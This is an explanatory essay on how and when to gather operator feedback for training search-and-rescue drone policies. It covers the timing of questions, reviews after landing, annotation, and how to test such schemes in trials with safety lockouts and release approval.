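A drone's request for help protects the current mission, while a learning query improves later ones. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to compare the two. Its method, COIL, treats teaching like opening a warehouse, which costs a lot at first but can then serve many customers. COIL considers all the tasks ahead and chooses the mix of requests for help, lessons and preferences that takes the least effort from the person.

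Suppose the operator needs 24 seconds to steer a drone across a ravine, or 90 seconds to teach it to cross alone. Teaching saves time if the drone will cross at least four times. If the lesson works only half the time, so the operator still has to help with half the crossings, teaching saves time only if the drone will cross at least eight times. In experiments by Vats and colleagues, planning ahead like this cut costs by 12% to 20% in simulation and by 23% on a real conveyor, compared with the best alternative.

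For drones that share a policy, the developers should count crossings by the whole fleet. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a system in which an operator's corrections to any robot help train one policy for all of them. Counting the whole fleet's crossings can make almost any question look worthwhile. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 ravine crossings a year, and an answer has a 10% chance of saving two seconds per crossing. The expected saving is 200 seconds a year, far more than the 8 seconds of extra waiting that one question causes in the drone search.

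But this compares asking now with never asking. If the operator could answer just as well tomorrow, the fleet would lose only about half a second of that saving by waiting a day. A second saved on a routine flight next year is also worth less than a second of delay for someone injured on the hill. A large fleet therefore justifies asking the question at some point, but rarely during a busy search. The exceptions are questions whose answers depend on details the operator will soon forget.

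When machines share a policy, many of their questions are also redundant. In *Fleet Supervisor Allocation*, Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2025) choose which robots to supervise so that the supervision helps as much of the fleet as possible. The table gives invented values for three drones, two of them flying over similar ravines.

| Question about | Value to drone 1 (ravine) | Value to drone 2 (ravine) | Value to drone 3 (moor) |
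|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Drone 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Drone 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the operator has time for two questions, ranking the drones by how much each would gain from a question about itself selects drones 1 and 2. The formula in Oguzhan A.'s (2024) explanation of the method counts only the most useful answer each drone receives. Under this formula, questions about drones 1 and 2 are worth 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9, while questions about drones 1 and 3 are worth 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3. Repeatedly adding the robot that raises the total most guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value. In simulations with 100 robots, the method's return on human effort was up to 3.37 times that of earlier methods.

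### Keeping some room for learning

The safest rule for a drone search is to put mission requests first and fit learning queries into the remaining time. However, a learner that gets feedback only on problems the drones report will miss the mistakes they make with confidence.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies this problem in a system that either answers a case itself or sends it to a queue of human experts. The system finds out whether its own answer was right only if it sends the case. If it is right 70% of the time, there is a 34% chance that its first three reviewed answers are all correct, after which it might stop sending cases and never discover its error rate.

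Their algorithm avoids this by acting on a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy, and it sends a case only when the risk of error outweighs the harm of a longer queue. This caution requires many answers. Over 1,000 rounds, three correct answers out of three give a lower estimate of 5%, and thirty out of thirty give 74%. At 22 questions an hour, a drone operator would take over 80 minutes to answer thirty, and the algorithm needs a separate estimate for each level of confidence.

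*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) limits the number of learning queries more directly. Its system sends a social media post to a human reviewer if the expected harm avoided is greater than the delay it causes for other posts. A separate queue holds posts whose labels would improve later decisions, but only one at a time. Reviewers handle this post first, which would be the wrong order for a drone search. The limit of one would still help by stopping old questions from piling up when the operator is busy.

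### Supervising several software agents

Until recently, few people outside control rooms and laboratories supervised several autonomous systems at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who run several agents at once for *ParallelPilot*. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took extra effort. They easily missed errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting unnoticed for an answer. Cummings and Mitchell measured similar waits with drones, when operators lost awareness of the situation.

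Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a record of each agent's work, and highlights agents that need attention. Sixteen people did short programming tasks with and without it.

| Average per person | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |

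People also reported that tracking agents and switching between them took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The experiment tested the whole tool, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from highlighting questions. People had only 20 minutes per condition and didn't have to review the code.

The lack of improvement in redirecting agents is a concern for reward learning, because a better display may let one person supervise more agents and answer more of their questions without making the answers better informed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing agents when they configure them and plan the work, and continue as they verify the results. A system that learned only from answers given while the agents were running would miss much of what these developers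 do to express what they want.

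## Can feedback be collected before or after the mission instead?

A policy trained on an operator's answers mostly helps later missions, so developers could ask all their questions before take-off or after landing, without interrupting the operator during the search. But before the mission the operator doesn't know what will happen, and afterwards they know how it ended and have begun to forget what happened.

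### Before take-off

An operator with nothing else to do could compare simulated search patterns at six seconds per comparison, giving 300 answers in half an hour. At the drone search's rate of 22 answers an hour, collecting that many would take almost 14 hours. The half-hour should not come between the emergency call and the launch, because it would delay the search for the missing walker. But operators can give general preferences, such as how thoroughly to search a ravine, on a training day.

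Other preferences depend on the mission. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) tested a quick way to state them. Ten public-safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, read a realistic briefing about a backpacker missing in the Colorado mountains, then used a tablet to show which parts of a 39-square-kilometre area a drone should search. They could tap places to visit or avoid, prioritise features such as trails, or sketch an area and add an instruction such as "Go west of the field".

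The program, RINAO, divides the map into 100-metre cells and gives each cell the value

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where φ measures how well the cell fits a feature and w is that feature's importance. For trails, φ is 1 on the trail and falls to 0.37 at 100 metres. The program starts with higher weights for anything the operator has sketched or given priority, then adjusts all the weights to fit the taps. It assumes that the operator marks a cell as a place to visit, not one to avoid, with probability

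P(visit) = 0.1 + 0.8 / (1 + exp(−r))

This is the usual choice model with a lapse rate of 0.2, so a single mistaken tap can't change the map much. A drone's planner can add r to its existing reward.

Ray and colleagues compared RINAO with a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from examples of behaviour, in this case flight paths that the same experts drew. They then checked both sets of inferred values against the experts' other answers.

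| Measure | RINAO | IRL | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with features people listed and ranked themselves (1 is perfect) | 0.18 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Match with people's ranking of given features (1 is perfect) | 0.43 | 0.39 | No |
| Value of people's own best paths, relative to the program's | 0.45 | 0.38 | No |
| Agreement with people's choices between two routes | 57% | 49% | No |
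| Error in the value of 21 places (0 is perfect) | 0.025 | 0.062 | Yes |

RINAO's clearest advantage, in the last row, is hard to interpret. For each place, the researchers divided the squared error by the method's own uncertainty (its variance). If two methods have the same error but one has twice the variance, that method's score is half as large. Ray and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the two methods handle uncertainty, so it may not mean that RINAO's values were closer to the experts'.

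RINAO also needed 1.74 seconds of computing time, compared with 13.97 for IRL, and 1.6% as many points on the map. Neither figure measures the operator's effort, since the point count includes every point along a drawn path and a person may draw many points in one stroke. The researchers did not report how long people took to enter their preferences with either method.

The 57% agreement on routes is more worrying for developers who want to ask everything in advance. The experts had just described what they wanted, in calm conditions, yet the program predicted their choices only slightly better than guessing between the two routes, which would score about 50% at most. Part of the problem was that the program lacked some of the information it needed, such as data on the peaks and ridges that several experts cared about.

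One expert listed footprints as an important feature, which Ray and colleagues treat as a misunderstanding because footprints are not on the map. But a searcher may well care most about something that nobody can map before the search begins. An operator also cannot object beforehand to behavior that the drone has not yet shown.

People may also not know what they want until they see the consequences. One expert revised the inputs 17 times, looking at the inferred values each time, and still considered starting again. The program keeps no preferences from one calculation to the next because the mission may change suddenly. An operator could therefore update the map in flight, but this would bring back the interruptions. The experiment involved no flying, so it can't show how long a map made before take-off stays useful.

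### After landing

Many teams already meet after a mission to discuss recent events and try to learn from them, and developers could ask for feedback then. *Debriefs*, a review of research on these meetings, lists other names for them, including after-action reviews and hot-washes. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli note that the US Army has used debriefs for decades and that aviation and medicine increasingly use them too. *Debriefs* cites their 2013 meta-analysis for its estimate that good debriefs can make teams about 25% more effective.

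That figure measures how well teams perform, not how accurately people judge what happened. A group discussion may make individual ratings worse if everyone follows the first person to speak. Operators should therefore rate the drones' behaviour before the discussion starts.

Operators would also need help choosing what to rate. A four-hour search with four drones produces 16 hours of video. If each clip lasts 30 seconds and rating it takes another 10, an operator can rate 30 clips in 20 minutes. That is more than the 22 answers an hour that fit into the mission, but the clips cover less than 2% of the video.

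A recording can also help people remember what they were thinking, as in cued-recall debriefing. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) used first-person video in this way with people who had attended incidents for the UK Fire and Rescue Service, and found that their decision-making differed markedly from the process that official guidance assumed. Drone operators may likewise depart from the priorities they state at a briefing, which is a reason to ask them again afterwards.

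But recordings also change what people report. Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, showed 97 students a two-minute theft in virtual reality while a simulated camera recorded from chest height. The headset had a 110-degree field of view and the camera only 60, so people could see things the camera missed. A week later, before giving their final account, some watched their own footage and others watched an unrelated video.

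Accounts were fuller and more accurate after people had watched their own footage. The footage also helped people who had already written an account remove their errors. But people also left out true details that the camera had not recorded. Similarly, a drone operator might approve a quick pass because they heard over the radio that the walker was diabetic, then watch the silent video and decide that the drone should have been more thorough. A replay should therefore include the radio traffic and the operator's screen as well as the drone's video.

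It may also help if developers ask drone operators for a rating from memory, show them the replay, and then allow a second rating. Developers should keep both ratings, since people who revise their answers may delete something true. According to Force Science News' *Major City Chiefs Association Weighs In on Video Reviews*, the Police Executive Research Forum similarly recommended in 2023 that interviewers ask police officers what they saw, heard, felt and believed before showing them any video.

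After even a few minutes, it can be hard to tell whether someone is remembering or reconstructing. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) asked 12 people with no special training to watch eight minutes of video of two robots while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Afterwards, the participants watched replays and explained why they had looked from one view to another. The researchers did not ask during the monitoring because this could have changed where people looked. They also asked only about the last five minutes, partly to reduce forgetting.

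People could usually give a plausible reason, but several doubted it was the real one. One said the replay might make them "fake remember". Longer videos also made recall harder. Zhou and colleagues had no independent record of people's reasons, so they couldn't measure how often the explanations were wrong. Adams and colleagues didn't measure how quickly people forget, because everyone in their experiment waited a week. It is therefore unclear how much more accurate a rating would be ten minutes after landing than the next morning.

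### Judging by the outcome

Once operators know where the walker was, they may judge each search pattern by whether it found him, which is a form of hindsight bias. *When Should Investigators Watch Video Evidence* (2025), an article for law enforcement, describes a similar difficulty for investigators who review video of an officer's use of force and must try to see it as the officer did. The article does not measure the effect, and none of the experiments described here measured it in ratings of autonomous systems.

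Judging by outcomes could mislead a reward model. Suppose a second pass over a ravine finds the walker one time in ten. Finding him is worth 100 points and each pass subtracts 1, so the second pass is worth 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 points on average. An operator who judges by outcomes prefers the double pass in the one successful case and the single pass in the other nine. With β = 1, the reward model scores the double pass lower by ln 9, or about 2.2. More missions wouldn't correct this, because each comparison counts equally, whether the outcomes differ by 99 points or by 1.

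Developers can stop the replay before the outcome appears and ask what the drone should do next, given what the team knew at that point. This would work poorly for an operator who took part in the search and remembers the ending, but better for someone who wasn't there.

### Press now, explain later

A compromise is to give the operator a button that marks a moment for later review. When a drone does something odd, the operator presses the button and goes back to the search. After the drones land, the program replays the marked moments and the operator answers questions about them.

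Pressing the button should delay drone requests only a little. A full question makes them wait about 8 seconds longer in total, while a one-second press adds 0.03 seconds by the same formula, or about 0.3 seconds if the operator needs another two seconds to refocus. The real delay from a press could be longer than calculated because operators will often want to press the button when they are busy.

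A single button records when an event happened but not what the operator thought of it. Two buttons, for good and bad, would also record the operator's judgement before the outcome was known, with almost the same effort. Since people react late, the program would also need to save data from the period before each press.

The larger problem is that people may not press the button. *Fatigue Analyses From 16 months of naturalistic commercial motor vehicle driving data* (Wiegand, Hanowski and colleagues, 2008) describes a field trial with 103 truck drivers and 34,230 hours of driving. The researchers told drivers to press a red button after any critical incident. The button opened a microphone for 20 seconds so they could explain what had happened. Software also searched the sensor data for events such as hard braking and swerving, and analysts checked the video.

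| How the researchers found the event | All safety-critical events | Crashes, including tyre strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | 1,196 | 17 |
| Analyst noticed it on video | 20 | 12 |
| Driver pressed the button | 1 | 0 |

Drivers may have pressed the button during some events attributed to sensors in the table. But nothing else had flagged the 20 events in the second row, so drivers did not press the button for any of them, even though 12 were crashes. Seven of the 12 were tyre strikes, which a driver might not notice. Other drivers may have been too busy, forgotten about the button, or preferred not to draw attention to a mistake.

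The drivers had to explain at once, so this study did not quite test marking a moment now and explaining it later. A button that only marks the moment would be easier to use, and a drone operator at a console may have more chances to press it than someone steering a truck. Still, the result suggests that relying on the button alone is risky. There is little other evidence. Whitnall (2021), in *Capturing Real Time Decisions and Their Supporting Rationale in High-Risk Policing Environments*, notes how little is known about recording decisions during fast-moving police incidents.

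Software can mark some moments without the operator's help. For some robot recordings, the annotation system in *HELP* analyses the robot's movements and proposes moments that might show progress or failure. Annotators then add, remove or change these marks. A drone console could similarly mark sharp turns, takeovers and possible sightings. It would still miss the problem if a drone flew smoothly while searching the wrong slope, so the button would remain useful for problems that only the operator recognises.

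### A second person

Developers can also give the recordings to someone who had no part in the mission, which is common in robotics. For *Event2Reward* (2026), ten annotators labelled 8,146 robot recordings, one annotator per recording, without seeing a language model's labels for the same recordings.

Annotators with undivided attention can produce a lot of feedback. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters browsed recordings of people interacting with a program in a virtual environment and marked moments where things got better or worse. They made about 14 marks per five-minute episode and about 5.1 million in total. At the same rate, one hour of video from one drone would yield about 168 marks. Developers can also hide the outcome of the search from annotators, but not from the operator.

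But an annotator can judge only what the recording shows. *EndoRSI* (2026) reports tests of a robotic endoscope that independent evaluators scored from video. They couldn't tell when someone had pressed the emergency stop, so the researchers had to count safety events from notes made during the trials. In the truck study, Wiegand and colleagues could not rate drowsiness in 18% of the recordings they selected, mostly because something hid the driver's face or eyes.

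Adding logs and radio recordings would fill some of these gaps, but not those where the operator's reason never reached the console. Developers could have annotators review most of the video and send the operator only the clips where the annotators disagree or ask for context. Ten such clips would take the operator under seven minutes at 40 seconds each.

### Costs and gaps compared

In the table, "tested" means that an entry is based on experiments or field data, though mostly not from drone operators. The other entries are inferences or calculations. None of the studies compared all these methods with the same people.

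| Method | Mission cost | Accuracy | Delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | None, if it doesn't delay the launch | Predicted 57% of route choices (tested) | None, since the answers are ready at launch | Only situations that people can foresee |
| During the mission | Slower work and more errors (tested) | More random choices under load (tested) | Seconds or minutes | About 22 answers an hour in the drone search |
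| After the mission, with replay | None | Fuller and more accurate accounts, but with the loss of some details not on camera (tested); hindsight bias | Minutes to days | Less than 2% of the video in 20 minutes |
| Marked, then reviewed | About a second per mark, plus time to refocus | Keeps the original judgement only if the button records it | A mark at once, an explanation after landing | Only what the operator notices and marks, which was very little among truck drivers (tested) |
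| Separate annotator | None | Misses events and reasons that are not on the recording (tested) | Hours to days | Potentially all the video |

Most questions about how the drones search can wait until they have landed. Developers need to ask during the mission only when the answer depends on something that the operator will forget and the console doesn't record. The button would be the easiest way for operators to mark when this happens. Until someone shows that operators use it reliably, developers should also ask a few short questions during quiet periods.

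## How should a feedback scheme be tested before operational use?

Even a few short questions in quiet periods could delay a search. Before a rescue team relies on a feedback scheme, developers need a trial that measures both whether the scheme is harmless and whether the answers are worth collecting.

### What aviation and defence guidance requires

The US rule for flight-deck equipment on large aeroplanes, reproduced in LegalFix's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires applicants to show that trained crews can safely do all the tasks the equipment is for, using it "individually and in combination with other such systems and equipment". By the same standard, developers would have to test a question panel alongside the map, the radio and the drones' alerts. The FAA's advice on meeting the rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013),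 aims to minimise errors caused by design and to help crews detect and manage the rest. A question panel should therefore at least let operators undo a mistaken answer.

For US defence projects, DoD Instruction 5000.89 (2020) calls for developmental testing "with actual operators performing end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment". DoD Instruction 5000.98 (2024) replaced the earlier instruction's material on operational and live-fire testing, but this requirement concerns developmental testing.

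There is less guidance on what to measure, so developers will have to work out much of the test themselves. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the department's models and measures of people working with autonomous systems "not yet comprehensive or mature". According to GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, aviation guidance also lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots.

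### The performance operating characteristic

A single pair of scores on two tasks reflects both the quality of the feedback scheme and how the operator chose to divide attention between the tasks. Testers can separate the two by plotting a performance operating characteristic, a curve that shows the best combinations of performance a person can reach by shifting effort from one task to the other.

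Navon and Gopher (1978), in *Interpretations of Task Difficulty in Terms of Resources*, explain how to measure the curve that shows the trade-off in performance between two tasks. Experimenters keep both tasks the same and use instructions or payments to change how much each one matters. Each level of emphasis gives one point on the curve. Repeating this at several levels of difficulty gives a family of curves.

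In the drone search, one axis would be the mission score and the other would be feedback quality, measured as information per question asked, with ignored questions counting as zero. The table gives invented results for two designs, as percentages of what the same operators achieve when they do each task on its own.

| Instruction | Full-screen question: mission | Full-screen question: feedback | Side panel: mission | Side panel: feedback |
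|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mission first | 97 | 30 | 97 | 55 |
| Treat both equally | 88 | 60 | 92 | 75 |
| Put the questions first | 70 | 85 | 80 | 90 |

Suppose a trial didn't tell operators which task to prioritize, and those with the full-screen question happened to put the mission first while those with the side panel treated both tasks equally. The mission scores would be 97 with the full-screen question and 92 with the side panel, so the developers might reject the side panel. The curves show that the side panel is the better design, because at a mission score of 97 it provides nearly twice as much information as the full-screen question.

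The slope of the curve shows how much mission performance falls as feedback quality rises. With the side panel, moving from the first instruction to the second raises feedback quality by 20 points and lowers the mission score by 5. Moving on to the third raises feedback quality by only 15 more points and lowers the mission score by another 12. A rescue team would probably want to stay close to the first instruction.

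Navon and Gopher consider the drop in performance when people go from one task to two a poor indicator of competition for limited mental capacity. Tasks can interfere in other ways, and people may work harder when they have more to do. For example, a panel that covers the map harms the search even when the operator has plenty of attention to spare. The drop still matters to the rescue team, but the developers can't work out what to fix from the drop alone.

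On a flat stretch of the curve, operators could improve their feedback without harming the mission. *The Dynamics of Capacity Allocation in Single and Dual Task Performance* found such plateaus, but it also found that people only nominally followed instructions about how to divide their effort. Testers should therefore check that the three instructions produced clearly different behaviour before drawing a curve through the results.

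### A test for the four-drone search

Each operator would work at three task loads, with a drone request every two minutes, every 40 seconds or every 30 seconds. If each request takes 24 seconds to handle, utilisation would be 20%, 60% and 80% respectively. At each load, the operator would do five half-hour sessions in random order.

| Session | Who handles the drones' requests | Questions | What it measures |
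|---|---|---|---|
| Mission only | The operator | None | The mission score without feedback |
| Feedback only | A colleague | Yes | The best feedback this operator can give |
| Both, with each of the three instructions | The operator | Yes | Three points on the curve |

The fifteen sessions would take seven and a half hours, so they would have to be spread over several days. The mission score should include tasks that have no alarm, since performance on those tasks suffered most in Monk and colleagues' experiment. Workload ratings are useful too, but they can't replace the mission score.

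If the developers claim that their program times its questions well, they also need a group that gets the same number of questions at other times. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a US Air Force experiment with a similar purpose. The level of automation changed in response to each participant's performance in one group and on a timetable in the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, but the first group had significantly more changes, which made the comparison harder to interpret. Ruff and Calhoun recommend pairing participants. In the drone search, one operator would get questions when the program classified them as free, and a partner would get questions at the same times whatever they were doing.

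Developers should test whether the drones have learned anything from the answers, because the number of answers doesn't show this. They should train one policy on answers from the combined sessions and another on answers from the feedback-only sessions, then compare both with the original policy on new simulated searches, using a measure the rescue team cares about, such as the time taken to find the walker. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, cautions that technical measures of an AI system may not track its operational performance, so a reward model that predicts more answers correctly is not enough. If the drones don't find the walker any sooner, there is no reason to ask operators the questions, even if asking does no harm.

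### Ground truth for preferences

Developers can compare the answers an operator gives while busy supervising with the answers the same operator gives later, with time to think, because preferences have no correct answers to check against. A few days after each session, the operator would judge the same pairs of search patterns again, with no other tasks. They would judge some pairs twice, with A and B swapped, so that a habit of clicking "A" doesn't look like consistency.

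Suppose the operator picks the pattern they really prefer with probability C when calm and B when busy, and that mistakes are independent and equally likely for every pair. Then

chance that two calm answers agree = C² + (1 − C)²

chance that a busy and a calm answer agree = BC + (1 − B)(1 − C)

If calm answers agree with each other 79% of the time, their accuracy, C, is 88%. If busy answers agree with calm ones 59% of the time, the accuracy of busy answers, B, is 62%. Treating the calm answers as the truth would understate the operator's accuracy when busy, giving 59% instead of 62%, because calm answers contain mistakes too.

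This method can give misleading results. An operator who remembers the first answer may repeat it, and one who knows where the walker turned up may change it. If fear of blame makes the operator too cautious both during the mission and afterwards, the answers will agree but still be biased. Questions with known answers, based on Ghosal and colleagues' method, would avoid these problems, but they test how well operators apply a given preference under load, not how well they express their own.

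### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Finding no significant difference between mission scores with and without questions does not show that a feedback scheme is safe. The trial may only have been too small, as Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that removing participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the groups any more alike. If a scheme lowered mission scores by half a standard deviation, a trial with ten operators in each group would find no significant difference about four times in five.

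A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the scheme's loss is acceptably small. Before the trial, the developers set a margin, Δ, which is the largest loss they would accept. The scheme passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores lies above −Δ. A scheme whose true loss is Δ or more therefore has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

Suppose mission scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is 5, and operators score 1 point lower when they are asked questions. With 10 people per group, the interval runs from about −10.4 to +8.4, so the trial can't rule out serious harm. With 63 per group, it runs from −4.5 to +2.5, and the scheme passes.

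The number 63 comes from a standard formula for two groups:

n per group = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, 1.96 corresponds to the one-sided 2.5% error rate, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance that a harmless scheme passes. With Δ = 0.5σ, the formula gives 62.7 per group. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) gives 64 per group for detecting a difference of the same size. The figures are so close because the two calculations mirror each other, as *Superiority and non-inferiority* (Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst, 2018) shows.

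Few studies of people and machines are this large. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, and a 75th percentile of 46. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) found a median of 36 across 84 studies. The last column below is calculated for two groups of equal size, a margin of half a standard deviation and a scheme that does no harm.

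| Study size | People in total | Chance that a harmless scheme passes |
|---|---|---|
| CHI median | 20 | 18% |
| Robot personality median | 36 | 31% |
| CHI 75th percentile | 46 | 38% |
| Size from the formula | 126 | 80% |

The Air Force experiment on adaptive automation had 24 participants. If its two groups were equal in size, it had only about a 21% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so its result is weak evidence about whether timing matters. Readers can spot this problem from a power analysis, but Bartlett and colleagues found that only 5 of 68 experimental papers at two robotics conferences reported one.

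Testing every operator both with and without questions reduces the number of operators needed, because differences in skill cancel out. If each operator's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 people in total are enough. But one session can affect the next. An operator who has spent half an hour answering questions may keep glancing at the empty panel afterward, which would lower the mission-only score and make the questions look less harmful than they are.

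The margin matters more than any of these refinements. Axelsson cites a review in which the smallest important difference on patient questionnaires was typically 0.25 to 0.5 standard deviations, but that range doesn't justify a margin of half a standard deviation in a rescue. If the time needed to find a walker has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, that margin allows a ten-minute delay. Reducing the margin to five minutes would require about 250 people per group. Dunn and colleagues argue that researchers should emphasise the interval so that readers can judge the possible loss against their own needs.

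A badly run trial can also pass a harmful scheme. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the EU's medicines regulator, explains that a trial unable to detect differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. It describes adding a third group on placebo as a direct check of whether the trial can detect them. The equivalent for the drone search would be a group that gets deliberately disruptive questions, which cover the map at busy moments. If that group's mission scores don't fall, the simulated search is too easy and can't show that any scheme is safe.

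Developers should also compare every new version of the scheme with a baseline in which operators receive no questions. If they compare each version only with the last, several losses that are each small enough to pass the test can add up to a large one.

### Students and trained crews

Participants in studies of technology often come from the university that runs them, as *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) notes. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) recruited people through campus fliers and analysed data from 36 of them, whose average age was about 23. Tests with such volunteers can reveal that a panel is confusing or covers the wrong part of the map, but not how much attention a trained crew has to spare. Practice makes routine decisions easier, and crews have habits for putting off interruptions, but their employers may use up that spare attention by giving them more drones.

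Students are even less suitable for measuring feedback quality. Someone who has never searched a hillside has no settled view on whether a ravine needs a second pass, so their answers may be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to workload. Students also know that no walker is in danger and that the experiment will soon be over. A half-hour session can't show whether operators will still read the questions after three months.

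Trained crews are hard to recruit in large numbers. The helicopter experiment in *Operator state monitoring for workload prediction and management* used five US Army test pilots. Developers could use students to choose between designs and save the crews for the final test. In that test, each operator would work both with and without the feedback questions. Developers could also pool results from several rescue teams. A Bayesian analysis could combine the crews' results with the students', but its conclusion would depend on how closely the developers assume students resemble crews.

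### Emergencies, lockouts and stopping rules

A scheme can pass on average mission scores and still be dangerous in an emergency, such as a lost radio link or two drones on a collision course. If 63 operators each face one emergency and none of them misses it, the miss rate could still be as high as 4.6%, with 95% confidence. Getting this upper limit below 1% would take about 300 emergencies without a miss. Testers can't just add more emergencies to each session, because operators who expect one every few minutes will watch for it.

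Testers should start some of the emergencies just after a question appears, to make them more informative. At 22 six-second questions an hour, a question is on the screen less than 4% of the time, so emergencies at random moments would rarely coincide with one.

The program should also have a query lockout, which blocks feedback questions during emergencies. The lockout would start, and withdraw any open question, as soon as the console registers a lost link, a collision warning or a possible sighting. The operator should also be able to start it with one key. It should stay on until the operator has dealt with the problem and had time to check the other drones. If the program stops receiving the console's alerts, it should stop asking feedback questions. The lockout would not block requests that a drone needs answered to stay safe. Because the lockout prevents the program from collecting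 feedback when the drones' behaviour matters most, the program should save those moments for review after landing.

Before the scheme moves from the simulator to live exercises, the team also needs to agree on a rule for pausing the trial. Suppose operators normally miss 1% of urgent alerts, and the rule is to pause after a second miss in the first 20 alerts. A harmless scheme would trigger a pause less than 2% of the time, while a scheme that raised the miss rate to 10% would trigger one about 61% of the time. Because the harmful scheme would not trigger a pause in the other 39% of trials, the team should also investigate even one alert missed while a feedback question is on the screen.

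### Who sees the answers and who approves changes

Operators have a reason to answer dishonestly if their employer uses the answers to judge them. Someone who steered a drone past a walker may rate that route as sensible for this reason. If managers reward people for answering many questions, operators will click faster. A trial with confidential answers would miss both problems. Developers could instead tell some operators that supervisors will see their answers, then compare those answers with ratings the same operators later give in private.

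The simplest protection is to keep the answers out of performance reviews. Complete anonymity would go too far, because developers need to trace a harmful change in the drones' behaviour back to the feedback that caused it. They could store answers under code numbers and let only safety investigators link the numbers to names.

An operator in charge of a search can tell a drone to make quicker passes because the missing walker is diabetic, but shouldn't be able to decide how every drone in the fleet flies next month. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reports that the US aviation regulator distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. A feedback scheme can stay in the "learned" category if the drones only record operators' answers during missions, and developers train and test each new policy before release.

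A named safety officer should approve each release, rather than the team whose success depends on collecting more feedback. The officer should have the power to refuse an update or restore the previous version, and should also decide whether an update calls for a new trial. For example, if a new policy makes the drones request decisions every 30 seconds instead of every 40, a trial at the lower load no longer shows that the feedback questions are harmless.
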